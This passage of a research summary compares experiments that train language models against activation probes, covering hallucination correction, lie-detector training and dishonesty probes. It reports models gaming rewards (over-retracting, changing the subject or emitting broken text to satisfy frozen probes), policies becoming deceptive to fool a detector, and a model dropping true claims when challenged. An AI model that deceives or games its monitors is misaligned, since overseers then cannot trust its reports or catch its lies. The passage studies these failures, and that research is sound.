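The 58% describes a complete system, in which probes monitor the model as it writes and the model inserts corrections into its answer. For each flagged claim, the system generates 32 possible responses and uses the probes to choose one. Prasad and colleagues divide the improvement into three parts, which their published counts make it possible to express as false claims per answer:

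| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting errors that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the policy itself, so someone who used the trained model without the probes would see a much smaller benefit. Still, the policy gained these points even though training never rewarded the original answers, which suggests that learning to correct mistakes also taught the model to make slightly fewer.

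The largest part of the improvement comes from placing corrections in the text. Once an answer contains a few corrections, the model makes fewer false claims afterward. It also makes fewer claims overall, about 59 instead of 64, but this explains little of the improvement because the share of claims that are false falls from 28% to 16%.

Much of this effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made 31% fewer false claims. That figure is for one response per flagged claim rather than the best of 32. The trained system's counts imply a reduction of about 57% with one response, so reinforcement learning added about 26 percentage points. SFT on the data used to train the reward probes did less well, reducing false claims by 39% with corrections inserted, in a single run.

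The final 13 points are a net figure. The monitor caught 56% of false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The monitor also wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer, and the trained model almost never maintained it. The untrained model maintained such claims between 29% and 43% of the time. The published reward rules give points for correcting and retracting but none for maintaining a true claim, which probably explains the change. The 58% figure already counts each true claim the model failed to maintain as a new error, but a model that withdraws true statements whenever someone challenges them still has an honesty problem for users.

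### What the probes cost, and whether the policy exploited them

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of labelling data for the probes, for which Gemini graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per search, that would add roughly $23,000. Probes would still be about 13 times cheaper for one training run, and developers could reuse them in later runs.

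A reward that takes little compute is useful only if the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. The most informative test uses grades from Gemini, which had web search and took no part in the reward during reinforcement learning. By those grades, corrections improved. Before training, the model successfully corrected 4% of the false claims that the monitor caught and retracted 13%. After 360 steps, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%.

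At step 60, the model retracted 50% of the false claims and corrected only 3%, fewer than at the start, because retracting was the easier way to earn reward. The adjustment for too many retractions then pushed it towards corrections. The combined success rate at the end was about the same as at step 60, so a large part of the later training went into replacing retractions with more useful corrections.

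The researchers also checked whether training had reduced false claims at the expense of quality, for example by making answers vaguer, with fewer claims that anyone can check. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, although the MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

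These checks found no sign of overoptimization within 360 steps, but most of them depend on Gemini, which both labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the finished model. A policy that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would therefore look successful. The researchers reduced this risk by checking more than 500 randomly chosen labels by hand. They also found one clear failure in about 3% of answers, where a wrong correction near the start contradicted the premise of the question and the model then kept retracting its own statements or refused to continue.

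### Why the outcomes differed

Goodfire credits the use of a frozen copy of the original model with keeping the policy from learning to evade the probes. During training, the probes read the frozen copy's activations as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

However, freezing the model can't explain the difference between the two experiments, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations. Their policies, too, could influence the detector only through text, and some still became almost entirely deceptive.

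Exploration and KL regularization don't explain the difference in outcomes either. Both teams used reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples. Cundy and Gleave trained on 150,000 responses with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Prasad and colleagues trained on nearly 12 million with a coefficient of 0.02, and they periodically reset the reference to the current policy. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the rewards have different scales. But if these two factors had decided the outcome, the second experiment should have gone worse than the first.

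The difference in incentives is a more likely explanation. Cundy and Gleave's labellers prefer lies, so a policy gains by deceiving them, and the detector has to outweigh that gain. In the other experiment, a false correction scores well only if the probe makes a mistake, and a true correction can score just as well. A policy that can learn the task therefore gains little by finding the probe's mistakes instead.

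Changing Cundy and Gleave's payoffs could test this. If an undetected lie earned 1 point, the same as the truth, a lie caught with probability $d$ would earn $1-2d$ on average. No lie would then earn more than the truth, and any lie the detector might catch would earn less. Neither team tried such payoffs. They would also be hard to achieve with real labellers, who can't be told to stop preferring lies they don't recognize.

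The tasks also differ. In DolusChat, the truth is in the prompt and the model chooses whether to report it. A hallucinating model often doesn't know the truth and may not intend to mislead. Prasad and colleagues gave the model an easy honest option, since it could earn a good reward by retracting a claim it couldn't correct. They also trained their reward probes on about 628,000 graded responses, while Cundy and Gleave trained their detector on about 3,000 pairs. Any of these differences could have contributed. A fall in false claims doesn't show that a probe reward would stop a model from lying about something it knows.

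### Training directly against a dishonesty probe

A more recent experiment does address deliberate lies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B using only dishonesty probes and a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. The probes read the activations of the model being trained, and the gradient passes through the probes, so the model can change its score much more directly than in either of the other experiments.

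Updating the probes during training turned out to be critical. In related experiments on harmful requests, the researchers trained models against probes whose weights never changed. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers instead updated the probes after every training step to keep up with changes in the model, harmful compliance fell substantially. "Frozen" can therefore refer to two different designs. These experiments fixed the probe while the model changed, which made the probe easy to exploit, whereas Prasad and colleagues froze the model that the probe reads.

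The honesty experiment used updated probes and 100 evaluation prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to say something false and checks whether its answer contradicts the belief it otherwise states. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, with no loss of general ability. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote it, while the trained model pointed out that the premise was false.

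Training against a probe could also make dishonesty harder to detect afterwards, but it didn't here. New probes fitted to the trained models rated a dishonest response as more dishonest than an honest one 98% to 99% of the time, about as often as before training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) likewise found that retraining probes after optimization restored high detection accuracy. However, the new honesty probes were fitted to the same kind of data as the probes used in training, which makes this a weaker test than one on unfamiliar lies.

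A probe's score also can't specify what a good answer looks like. In the experiments on harmful requests, the models rarely refused. They often changed the subject or produced broken text, which scored well on the probe but was no help to the user. In the honesty experiments, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

Like the objective in the work on hallucinations, this one did not reward lying. None of the three experiments tested updated probes, or probes trained on the much larger set of labels that Prasad and colleagues used, with users or labellers who reward convincing lies. Developers who train on human approval may face that combination. It is also unknown whether the gains would survive longer training. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimization could eventually make evading the probe easier than learning the task.
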